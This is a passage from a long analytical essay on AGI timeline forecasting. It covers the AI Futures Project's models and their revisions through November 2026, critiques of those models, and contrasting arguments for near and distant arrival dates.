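As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total cannot exceed T ÷ 0.1. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. This table gives the dates without adjusting for faster research, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
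|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that could manage only 15 billionths of a second of work in 2025 would be eight months behind one that could manage 15 minutes. When a Reddit user ran the forecasters' code with the smaller figure, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, because half the runs used steady doubling, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

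The 10% figure therefore mattered more than almost anything else in the model, but the original code assigned it no uncertainty. The forecasters had argued that long tasks differ less than short ones do, so going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. But titotal doubted this, because an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience, and an AI model has far fewer examples of such jobs to learn from.

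Another of their arguments supported the opposite conclusion. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, the older models were ready well before their release dates, and horizons grew more slowly than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

#### The reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, and apologised for a widely shared graph that didn't closely match the model's typical output. They also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been in the model, since their dates for it didn't fit well with their own projection of time horizons. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Their best argument for the curve was that someone who can complete a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas going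 from a one-day project to a ten-day one may require many.

Lifland had already built an updated version, which gave medians of 2029 and 2030 and still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%. He said that someone who rejected the accelerating curve but accepted the rest of the model would get a much lower chance, though still above 10%.

Other forecasters were divided. One forecaster who had run the same code reports in *The practical value of flawed models* having set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspect, but still defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

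titotal was right about the curve. Some acceleration is plausible, but measurements of tasks lasting minutes or hours can't show when the acceleration will begin or how strong it will be, and in this model those two assumptions nearly fixed the date. The criticism also had an effect. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down.

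### The AI Futures Model

The group published a new model on December 31, 2025. It starts with projections of computing power and the number of human researchers, and divides the automation of AI research into three stages.

In the coding stage, the model adds the work of AI agents to that of human programmers to get total coding labour. More coding labour lets a company run more experiments, up to the limit of its computing power. The experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and the resulting AI can take over more of the coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder.

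In the next stage, AI takes over research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Researchers with better taste make more progress with the same computing power. The inputs include how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one (about four times, by the August 2026 estimates) and how quickly AI's taste improves as models get better. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which the AI Futures Project defines as the point when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

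From there AI improves itself, and whether progress speeds up depends on whether AI researchers become more productive faster than the research gets harder. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes AI researchers twice as productive, while each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the total stays under two years however many doublings follow. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, each takes a quarter longer than the one before, and progress slows down.

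The arithmetic is the same as in the curve that titotal criticised. The new model is better because it derives the acceleration from separate factors that researchers can try to measure, such as the difficulty of finding new ideas. It also limits how fast AI research can go, because experiments still need chips.

The new model's date for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. That assumption proved very important in November 2026.

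### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

At first, the AI Futures Model estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive from the time horizon it would need, which nobody knows. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of that requirement was an 80% horizon of one year, while Lifland's was 125 years. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated how far their differences moved the date. Kokotajlo's settings gave June 2028. Changing his doubling time of 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved the date to October 2028, and also raising the required horizon to 125 years moved it to December 2029.

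At a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would take 31 months to grow 125-fold. In the model, this took only 14 months because the horizon grew faster than exponentially. The curve was different, but the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth, which titotal had criticized, still made a large difference to the date.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it's unclear whether any finite horizon is enough for an Automated Coder and that people disagree strongly about how much the horizon's growth will accelerate. In August they therefore added two other measures, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company.

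#### Extrapolating coding uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, the gain that AI adds. If it keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

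If uplift is only 1.2 today, the gain has to grow 95-fold, from 0.2 to 19. That is 6.6 doublings, which take about 33 months, until May 2029. The next table changes the other inputs too.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
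| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | spring 2030 |

The method's main attraction is that the date hardly depends on the uplift needed, whereas the required time horizon was the most doubtful input in the time-horizon method. The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it differ widely. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's second trial with programmers, and the figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff poll in April. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. He also took into account a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as fast.

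METR's figures are probably too low for August 2026 because they are based on older tools. If uplift was 1.2 at the end of 2025 and the gain then doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 1.6 by August. That would put the Automated Coder in September 2028, only four months later than Kokotajlo's estimate.

The doubling time is harder to defend. Anthropic's reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth felt slower.

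The two Anthropic figures aren't very comparable, however. The 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a different poll. Subtracting one also makes the growth rate very sensitive to the first figure. If it had been 1.5, the gain would have doubled about every 2.7 months. If those 30 people had overstated their speed as much as the programmers in METR's first trial did, their true uplift would have been below 1 and the formula wouldn't work.

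A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether uplift is the right measure. The best programmers might far exceed a 32-fold uplift before any manager was ready to ask an AI first. Or programmers' gains might level off, while managers with no programming skill learned to get what they wanted directly from AI and stopped asking their staff.

In the full model, the share of coding that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, so the doubling time gets shorter as the Automated Coder approaches. The full model also calculates the uplift needed instead of taking it as an input, and Kokotajlo's median settings give about 32. The simple version uses 20 because a company might have AI do all its coding even if AI did some tasks less efficiently than people.

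#### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has been rising by about 15 points a year. So far, the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

They expect growth to slow, and their median estimates of current growth range from fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the revenue needed would move the date by about 15 months. Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers or raising its profit margins. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which test scores and staff surveys do not.

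#### What the agreement is worth

The forecasters run the model separately with each method and take a weighted mixture of the results, with the most weight on uplift. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He was struck by this and became slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. The group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs. Lifland and colleagues concede they may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

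Such a bias could easily arise, because nobody has measured how much revenue companies would have when an Automated Coder arrives. A person who already expects one in 2028 will tend to find the revenue that companies might have in 2028 about right, so Kokotajlo's guesses could agree even if he did no calculation.

The three methods also share most of the model. They differ in how they set the capability level for an Automated Coder, but they use the same projections of computing power and research to estimate when AI will reach that level. An error in those projections would shift all three dates in the same direction.

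Suppose each method's date is typically off by two years. If the errors were unrelated, the average of the three would typically be off by about 1.2 years. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, it would be off by about 1.9 years, hardly better than one method alone. The agreement still shows that the forecasters' guesses about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent, and a large conflict would have suggested that some of them were wrong. The agreement would be stronger evidence for the dates if different people had chosen the inputs without knowing one another's dates.

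Kokotajlo's fourth check was *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to 75%, which would put the arrival of the Automated Coder in mid-2027. The check uses measurements of real progress but applies them to a scenario built on Kokotajlo's own earlier expectations, so it isn't fully independent either.

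### How the forecasters' dates moved

In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, defined here as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), was decades away. By the end of 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, his median was 2030, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. It moved later throughout 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC |
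|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Much of the movement in forecast dates in 2025 came from changes in modelling. Lifland changed his forecast that summer partly in response to corrections, and he attributed his move to 2035 to early results from the new AI Futures Model. The four-year shift in dates therefore overstates how far AI progress fell short of forecasters' expectations.

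New evidence explains more of the change in April 2026. The AI Futures Project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Lifland calculated that shortening the doubling time by half a month moved the date about four months earlier, so Kokotajlo's new estimate could account for roughly a year of his year-and-a-half shift. Most of the rest probably came from his judgement of Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he lowered the horizon he required from three years to one.

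The main change in August was to the model, but the forecasters also agreed on what they were forecasting. Some had been assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although their published notes implied the opposite. They now all assume that progress goes as fast as is technically possible. Comparisons between forecasts made before and after August are therefore slightly unreliable, even for the same forecaster and milestone.

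#### Adjusting the model's output

Each forecaster adjusts the model's date, and Kokotajlo stays closest to it. In August he moved the model's date for the Automated Coder one month earlier and slightly narrowed the spread, with 10th and 90th percentiles of January 2027 and April 2030.

Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070. He puts the Automated Coder later than the model does because the model may contain mistakes that nobody has found, and because it assumes that training data will improve in step with algorithms. He had also distrusted the earlier model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder and said 2030 instead, which by August he thought looked more accurate. After the Automated Coder, he expects faster progress than the model predicts, because it leaves out AI that designs chips, makes them or speeds up the wider economy.

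Halstead joined the forecast in August with a median of January 2029. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He did see some reasons to expect earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research had found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected more spending on computing power than the model assumed. But he worried that AI might gain technical skill faster than trustworthiness and good judgement, in which case companies couldn't hand over all their coding.

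For the next step, from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, Halstead adjusted the simulated durations directly. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for delays that a simple mathematical model might miss. He also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in most runs, because automated chip production would make a very slow transition unlikely.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder were about two years apart in January, April and August. They work together, see the same evidence and use the same model, so new data moved both dates without settling their disagreement.

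### The November 2026 update

The disagreement narrowed in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project took the assessment to imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. The three methods had agreed on the date of the Automated Coder, but they all relied on a model that underestimated the acceleration.

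Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the group's forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, based on several quick calculations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
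| Extend the uplift that staff report exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

In the last method, the forecasters keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress in November by about as much as METR estimated. Half of these runs reach an SAR by February 2027. If the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moves later, because the speedup grows more slowly between the two months than in a typical run that matches only November.

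This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound and only its inputs were wrong. But the filter keeps only a small and unusual set of runs, and the forecasters couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. If its structure is at fault, the surviving runs may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. METR's estimate is also imprecise, since METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. The calculations in the table aren't fully independent, because most depend on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures. The group published them quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that they might contain errors.

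In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts similar reasoning that he had initially accepted. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt to calculate that twice the usual experimental computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. If the total speed-up is METR's 1.9, that would leave a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else.

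He also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers many times faster. He calculates that with a sevenfold speed-up, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli takes this to imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This is a useful check, but it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that was already helping researchers, rather than over having no AI.

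He also objects to the last step of the AI Futures Model, which treats TED-AI as a further milestone on the same path as the SAR. Many people with later dates expect a different bottleneck there, such as collecting data in fields outside AI research. METR's findings cover only AI research, so they give these people no reason to change their minds about TED-AI. This is the best reason to trust the group's date for the SAR more than its date for TED-AI.

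Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the November shift was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own acceleration. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027 and gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who debated him, put that chance at around 20% and has a median of 2040 for full automation.

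## Essays for arrival within years and essays for later dates

Kokotajlo and Erdil can read the same METR reports, but their dates are more than a decade apart. The gap comes from assumptions that the data don't yet settle, which people mostly argue about in essays and debates. They disagree over whether current methods will keep improving all the way to AGI, whether AI that does research will make research ever faster, and how long employers will take to replace people once AI can do their jobs.

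### The same jump again

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He compared GPT-2's abilities roughly to those of a preschooler and GPT-4's, four years later, to those of a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of that size in the following four years.

Aschenbrenner measured the growth behind AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. His abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) says that computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half. Together they make tenfold growth a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He added "unhobbling", meaning changes that let people get more out of a model, such as turning a chatbot into an agent. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*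 (2024) reports that he thought models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on unhobbling. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that effective compute grew about 300,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, it would grow only 10,000-fold in the next four years, so unhobbling would have to contribute another factor of thirty to match the earlier gain, and it is much harder to measure than chips. Aschenbrenner gave no probabilities, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* notes, and acknowledged that data might run short or algorithms might improve more slowly.

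The school grades are also imprecise. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, AI safety researcher Abram Demski put GPT-2's writing at middle-school level and GPT-4's at undergraduate level, several years of schooling above Aschenbrenner's grades for the same models. Benson-Tilsen objected that models learn mainly from what people have written, so progress could easily stall within the range of human ability.

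Demski accepted that this defeats the simple extrapolation. His better argument is that developers have twice raised the limit on what models can achieve. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. Training it on people's ratings as well raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers removes even that limit, because a program can confirm an answer that no person could have found.

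Todd updated his case in October 2026. He estimates that training computation is growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute is growing twelvefold. On that trend, by around 2028 a developer could train a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. But spending and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much past 2030. Todd argues that by then either AI will be able to sustain its own progress or progress will slow. He puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, though he thinks the heads of the AI companies are too optimistic.

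Todd writes that pretraining is already growing more slowly because developers found better uses for their chips. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 and now uses most of it, so its share has little room left to grow.

In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, a recorded version of the essay from 2025, Todd also gave the best argument he could find against his own view. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at vague, long ones that need a lot of background knowledge. Reinforcement learning helps little with those tasks, and the training data contain few examples of them. If most office jobs consist largely of such work, AI would remain a tool and earn too little to pay for training runs costing more than $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028. Competitors' free models would catch up within a year or two, profit margins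 would collapse, and money for the next model would become harder to find.

The financial half of that argument is weaker now. Annual revenue from frontier models was over $10 billion when Todd recorded the argument, and over $100 billion by October 2026.

He replies to the other half that METR's time horizons keep growing and that people can usually break a long task into short ones. Small gains in reliability then matter a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing twenty steps, while one that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. But the calculation applies only if somebody has already chosen the right twenty steps. Deciding what to build is much of what makes a vague task hard, and carrying out each step more reliably may not help an agent make that decision.

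### Learning from few examples and learning on the job

People learn from far less data than models do, which Benson-Tilsen treats as a sign that models lack something basic. He adds that a person who had memorised all the information stored in a model could do far more with it, connecting fields in ways that models don't.

Demski agrees about the shortcomings but doubts that they are fundamental. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same data, such models have matched GPT-2. He also notes that larger models generally need less data to learn the same thing. The BabyLM result is encouraging but modest, because GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. It shows that developers can reduce the amount of data a model needs, but it doesn't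 show that a model can gain an adult's abilities from as little data as a child gets.

The more common objection now is that models don't learn on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares them with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. A language model has something like the neocortex but nothing like the hippocampus. Developers adjust the network in large batches before release, and after that it stays fixed, even when a user tells the model that it did a good job.

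The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts the shortest timelines because he sees AI as like an employee who forgets each day's work overnight, and who would therefore never become much use, however clever. His median estimate for when AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does is 2032, according to *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's essay for Forethought.

One reply is that models can keep notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model that can read a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. If a task uses half of that, the other half is free for notes. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of notes each, would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released the next model, trained on more recent data, and the notes can start again.

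*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that notes only give a model information, and that real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. Sceptics think this concession is decisive, because they doubt that a sealed group of AI systems could invent a new science and build on it for decades if everything it discovered had to fit in its notes.

For ordinary jobs, time horizons are a partial test of whether models can accumulate knowledge over a task. If models couldn't, their horizons should stop growing once tasks became long enough to require it. Horizons were still growing at 27 hours, but that is less than an employee's first week.

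### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think language models are the wrong approach. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander supposes that these skeptics are right and asks how much that would delay AGI.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the remaining wait for something is about as long as the wait so far. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years. His figures fit a simple formula, in which *a* is the number of years since the last advance of that size:

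chance of another within t years = t ÷ (t + a)

The chance is 25% when t is a third of *a* and 75% when t is three times *a*. Alexander considered the first two advances in this table, and the third comes from his list of landmarks.

| Advance as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
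| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

Even if AGI needs another invention on the scale of the transformer, the formula gives a 25% chance of that invention by 2029. Alexander expects it sooner than the formula implies because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. He also thinks developers could exploit it quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the chips needed for that scale now exist.

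The answer depends heavily on which row applies. Alexander rules out the last row because the brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use one too. That is reasonable, but the critics could reply that AGI needs a new idea as basic as the perceptron, even if it still uses neural networks. The formula also estimates when the next large advance will come, and that needn't be the advance AGI requires. If only half of such advances would be enough, the chance by 2029 falls from 25% to about 12.5%.

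Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that developers have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, they would all turn to the ideas they had set aside, and progress would resume after some months of confusion. Something like this happened in 2024, when many people thought language models had stalled and OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That release persuaded Demski that the companies weren't stuck with one method. Reasoning models are still transformers, though, so 2024 is weak evidence about how fast anyone could replace the transformer.

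### Whether automated research will compound

Todd thinks AI able to do AI research could fit three to five years of progress into less than one. Demski went further in his debate with Benson-Tilsen, giving about a 50% chance that by 2029 a general AI would be improving itself rapidly and without any obvious limit.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people reach such numbers by an unstated induction. They see AI steadily succeeding at new kinds of task and conclude that it must soon do truly original work well, though it still does this badly. He questions this inference. In his view, a strong mind needs many separate algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each design over whole lifetimes, and people have found few of them so far.

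He uses "originality" to mean arriving at an idea for oneself, even if others had it first. A child mostly works out what a chair is and attaches the word later, but he argues that a language model takes both the concept and the word from human text.

A listener at the debate compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could name a weakness of language models and Demski could suggest a fix, but there would always be another weakness that nobody had thought of. A confident short timeline would therefore need a general theory of intelligence, which nobody has.

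Demski answered that developers can fail to improve a model any number of times, because each failure wastes only time and money, whereas in safety work the first missed problem could be fatal. He also said that people don't have to fix every weakness. If AI becomes good enough at the particular skills that AI research needs, it can fix the rest itself.

Mathematics has since provided some evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have read. At the time of the debate, Demski found that models asked to prove new theorems produced plausible arguments with an elementary error, and that newer models mostly made the error harder to spot. By 80,000 Hours' count, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, many of them open for decades.

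The mathematical results don't completely refute Benson-Tilsen. Demski had described a halfway stage, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, in which AI works out everything that follows from what people already know. Proving an old conjecture could belong to that stage, but forming a concept that nobody had thought to ask about might not. The results do strengthen Demski's second answer, which depends only on AI being able to work out what follows from existing knowledge, provided that better AI algorithms mostly come from known ideas and tests that need few resources.

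Demski acknowledged that his median date for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. If a specialist's forecast can move that far between conversations, a single essayist's date deserves little weight compared with the argument for it.

Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, objects to the loop for more practical reasons. In his 2025 case for multi-decade timelines, he argued that a researcher's job is about as messy as other office jobs, so AI won't automate it much sooner. He also expected a shortage of chips for experiments, especially since many algorithmic improvements show up only in very large training runs. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled.

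METR's assessment of Anthropic put AI's effect on overall progress at 1.7-fold, at a time when AI was still far from automating most office work. This counts against Erdil's claim that research will be no easier to automate than other jobs. But the effect is far short of tenfold. Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing at the time, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when chips are scarce.

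### From ability to replacement

Erdil's main argument for later dates starts from how much AI could earn by doing remote work. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, and got about $20 trillion, which is roughly what AI might earn if it did all this work. He took Nvidia's revenue as the best measure of the industry's growth, and a simple extrapolation reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

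He expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He thought this too pessimistic and chose a path between exponential and linear growth, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

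AI revenue has since grown faster than he expected. If frontier models earned about $10 billion a year in spring 2025 and $100 billion by October 2026, revenue grew about 4.3-fold a year. The next table starts from $100 billion and uses AI developers' revenue instead of Nvidia's, because it is closer to what customers pay for AI's work. The table also adds a lower target of $2 trillion, in case AI does the same work for a tenth of the wages.

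| Growth from October 2026 | Reaches $2 trillion | Reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold every year | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Doubling every year | early 2031 | mid-2034 |
| 4.3-fold at first, with the rate falling 30% at each doubling | late 2030 | 2042 |

Erdil wrote in 2025 that any slowdown would put automation decades away. With the new figures and the slowdown he assumed, reaching the higher target takes sixteen years and reaching the lower one takes four. The date depends more than he allowed on whether AI work is priced at human wages, and competition between developers makes a much lower price likely. But $100 billion is only about 0.5% of his estimate of the world's pay for remote work, and AI has replaced very little of that work so far.

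Erdil's figure of about twenty years came partly from a separate calculation. He assumed that AI would need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaced, and that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together did about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to four million brains. After twenty years of falling prices, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computation of every human brain alive. Like Cotra's anchors, this calculation depends on the brain being the right measure of how much computation AI needs. Erdil defends it by arguing that AI's advantage shrinks as its tasks become more human. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at researching a report.

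Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on adoption. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that advancing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, each with its own limits on its speed. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They think AI will transform the economy over decades and people will move into jobs that involve supervising it.

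In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander estimates the delay. He defines AGI as AI clever enough for 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance that it will be within ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread through workplaces after they became useful there, and AI has so far spread faster.

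The main disagreement is over whether AI can help with its own adoption. A company that bought computers in 1990 also had to hire technicians and retrain its staff. Alexander argues that AGI could do all that work itself, from the day after a firm signed the contract. Possible hold-ups by regulators account for nearly all the probability he gives to a delay longer than ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that laws, liability and managers' habits slow adoption, and that more capable AI doesn't remove them. The answer probably varies by trade. A firm can change its bookkeeping software in a month, but a medical regulator may want years of results before approving a product.

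Barriers to adoption matter least in AI research, the field that short timelines depend on most. AI companies need no licence to use their own models for research, they understand the work, and they have a strong incentive to automate it. Todd therefore expects most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while even if AI research speeds up dramatically. Alexander's median estimate for the gap between AGI and AI that outdoes the greatest human experts is four years, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before ordinary offices have finished adopting human-level AI. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace of economic obsolescence but wrong about how soon AI becomes hard to control.

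### What the laboratory leaders say

The heads of the AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Most of these statements come from 80,000 Hours, but the years Amodei named come from Ord's essay.

| Speaker | 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025: "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | July: "We are, like, in the singularity now" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026–27; February 2025: "almost certainly no later than 2030" | January: at most "a few years", if the exponential trend continues |
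| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2024: "as soon as 10 years"; January 2025: "probably 3–5 years away" | June: "only a few years out now" |

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed.

Hassabis made his large change in the winter of 2024–25, moving his date from about 2034 to between 2028 and 2030. His June 2026 remarks fit the same years. Altman's remarks contain no date, and nobody can check a claim that the singularity has begun. OpenAI's target is more useful because people will be able to see whether the company meets it. In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a goal, not a forecast, and it concerns only AI research.

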